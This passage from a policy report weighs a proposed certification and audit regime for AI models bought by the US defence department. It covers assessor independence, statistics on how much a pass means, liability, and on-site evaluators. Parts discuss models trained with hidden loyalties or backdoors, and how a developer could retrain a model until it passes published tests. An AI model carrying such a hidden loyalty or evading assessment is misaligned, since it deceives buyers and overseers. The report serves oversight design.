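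A sceptic could object that any such standard will be out of date before anyone uses it. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" or lag behind the industry, and CMMC's own standard is already a revision behind. But the parts of a standard that matter most for process claims need not change often. A rule that two people must approve a change makes as much sense for web pages as for the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Methods for searching a finished model do change quickly, so the department could put them in a separate document and revise it every few months.

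CMMC does more to ensure that assessors are competent than that they are independent, since contractors choose and pay their own. In AI, both competence and independence are in short supply. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that most researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Someone who knows enough to catch a developer's false claims may well have worked for that developer, or may hope to. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors, but these would shrink an already small pool of assessors.

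The shortage is less serious for the lower tiers than it sounds. Testing whether an engineer can edit a file alone requires an experienced auditor, but not one who can train a large model. Demand for auditors is also growing. Tam's *United States* reports that Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Some auditors could therefore start work a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against.

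The last premise, that false statements will be discovered, is unproven even for CMMC. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady run of Justice Department settlements over cybersecurity in 2025 and expects something similar for AI. Settlements show that the government can punish false statements, but not how many it misses. For AI, a log or a former employee could expose a false process claim, but a false claim about the model's behaviour might never be discovered.

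The signer who ordered the change remains the hardest case, and harsher penalties would not help much. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would make executives sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). But perjury is no easier to detect than any other false statement. Measures aimed at the people whose help the signer needs would probably be more useful. The head of training would also have to sign, and could not later alter the hashes the department held. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would add bounties for employees who report computing power the company has not accounted for.

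### What a pass would tell the buyer

A certificate's value depends on how often the assessor catches an altered model. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 model in 100 is altered, and that an assessor catches 75 per cent of altered models but wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones.

Out of 10,000 models, 100 are altered and 9,900 are sound. The assessor flags 75 of the altered models and passes 25. It flags 495 of the sound models and passes 9,405. Of the 9,430 models that pass, 25 are altered, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is altered from 1 per cent to about 0.27 per cent.

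In general, if p is the share of models that are altered, c the share of altered models the assessor catches, and f the share of sound models it wrongly flags, then

chance that a passing model is altered = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Now suppose the assessor catches only 10 per cent of altered models.

| Share of altered models caught | Altered models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance that a passing model is altered | Chance that a flagged model is altered |
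|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 | 9,405 | 0.27% | 13% |
| 10% | 90 | 9,405 | 0.95% | 2% |

A pass from the weaker assessor barely changes the buyer's estimate. But the two certificates would look identical. An official holding the weaker one might give the model more sensitive work or stop double-checking its output, and the certificate could then do more harm than good.

False alarms cause trouble too. A department that bought 20 models would expect one false alarm and would probably have no altered models. With the better assessor, about one flagged model in eight is altered, so investigating every flag is clearly worthwhile. If only one in 50 were altered, officials in a hurry would be tempted to ignore the flags or to prefer assessors who raised fewer.

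In published experiments, searches of small and medium-sized models for backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase have done at least as well as the better assessor. Testers looking for a narrow loyalty without knowing whom it served have done no better than the weaker assessor. A real assessor might also do worse than its record suggests, because a dishonest developer could run the published tests on its own model and retrain it until it passed. The government could limit this by keeping some tests secret. It could also plant loyalties in its own models, send them to assessors along with ordinary ones, and print each assessor's success rate on the certificates that assessor issues.

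Controls on training could achieve as much as a good search. If two-person approval and reliable logs prevented three-quarters of alterations, the share of altered models would fall from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent before any search. Adding the weaker search would lower it only to about 0.24 per cent, and adding the better one to about 0.07 per cent. Until searches for loyalties improve, tier 3's main advantage over tier 2 would be a more thorough check of the process and the records. A tier that certified behaviour alone would provide very little assurance.

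### Criticism of a "CMMC for AI"

Few people have criticised the idea directly, probably because the department has not published a draft. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner comes closest, under a headline about the Pentagon "setting a legal minefield for AI contractors". It describes the administration's direction as less bureaucracy with a real security requirement. Those aims may conflict, since a requirement is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company checks it.

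Law firms have mostly written about what contractors should prepare for. Crowell & Moring warn that CMMC caught many contractors unprepared despite its slow start, and expect the AI rules to influence security standards well beyond defence. If they are right, a poor standard could do damage outside the Pentagon too.

Others object to relying on companies' own statements, as tier 1 does. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) joined other organisations in a letter urging the Senate to make audits of advanced models mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026). The letter was about a general AI law, not defence contracts, but ARI also lobbied for Section 1513 and would presumably be unhappy with a framework that rested on self-assessment. The White House prefers a lighter approach. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive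 Orders* (2026) reports that President Trump described the voluntary accord as corporate "self-policing".

Tier 1 is defensible only if its uses really are minor and the department treats the signature as a way to get companies to keep records. It would fail if officials put important work in tier 1 to avoid waiting for an assessment.

### Liability without assessment

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, would rely on the courts. It proposes a model bill for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its AI causes even if it took reasonable care (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The institute compares advanced AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, which the law already treats as abnormally dangerous. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence, and that developers use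 contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms.

This design is attractive because it needs no assessors or written standard, and it lets the developer, which knows most about its own training, choose the precautions. It also closes a gap in the affirmation, because the company would pay even if its official had made an honest mistake.

Strict liability works less well for hidden loyalties, because somebody still has to notice the harm and trace it to the model. An analyst who reads a softened summary does not know that anything is missing. Strict liability spares victims from proving carelessness, but they must usually still prove that the product caused their loss.

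Liability and assessment can support each other. Training records would help a court decide what had gone wrong, and the prospect of paying damages would give a company a reason to keep checking for problems after it had passed its assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms as a backstop, with no blanket protection for developers. Under that approach, certification would not shield a company from liability if its model turned out to be disloyal.

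### Government evaluators inside the companies

House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and House Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. Jacobs argues that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

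Two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, are closer to CMMC. Hashim and colleagues explain that both rely on independent verification organisations. These organisations would have much the same role as C3PAOs. Under the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, a new under secretary of commerce would license them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

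Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a mixture of the two, in which independent evaluators would work inside companies with "employee-like access" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). California's governor has recommended ongoing oversight by independent evaluators (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*), but the legislature has not yet acted on the recommendation.

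Unlike an assessor who visits every three years, an evaluator who works in the building can watch training as it happens and notice when someone bypasses the approval rule. A worried engineer can also talk to them over lunch, which matters because so much depends on insiders speaking up. On-site evaluation is probably the strongest of the rival designs against loyalties trained into a model on executives' orders.

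The design has a legal difficulty under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, welcomed the continuing auditors in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, but thought the bill's clause on access to information had Fourth Amendment problems. A defence contract could avoid some of this difficulty, since a company that wants the contract can consent to inspection as one of its terms.

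A deeper problem is that the government may not be neutral. A hidden loyalty could serve a president or a defence secretary, and evaluators who answered to that person might overlook it. Evaluators would also be additional insiders, and one who could edit training data could plant a loyalty. Companies may have their own reasons to distrust the arrangement. The administration barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

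It would help to give evaluators read-only access to everything and to have them report to Congress as well as to the department. Brundage and colleagues propose several independently selected teams at AAL-4, so that no single team could hide a finding. The same reasoning supports keeping the outside assessor at tier 3 instead of leaving the assessment entirely to the government.

Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

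### Assessors paid from a common fund

The third alternative keeps private assessors but stops the company from paying them directly. Brundage and colleagues would require the money at AAL-3 to come from a source other than the company under audit, and they call for urgent work on new payment models for audits generally. The Gujarat trial suggests that a central fund, together with random assignment and re-checks, can make auditors more honest. Similarly, under Jayapal's proposal, charter fees from AI companies would pay for the regulator that manages federal testing.

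Anthropic's draft bill is less strict. CNA reports that it would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That would rule out a bonus for a clean report, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again next year would still have a reason to be lenient. Paying evaluators from a fund would remove that reason only if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

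Unlike Gujarat's fund, a fund for AI would get its money from only about five large developers, so each would supply a big share and could threaten to withhold it. Congress could prevent that by making the payments a compulsory levy, based for example on revenue.

The department could add such a fund to the illustrative scheme without changing what anyone signs or what the assessor examines. The levy could also pay for assessments of the small firms that adapt the large developers' models. This would remove much of the complaint about cost that helped stop CMMC's outside assessments.
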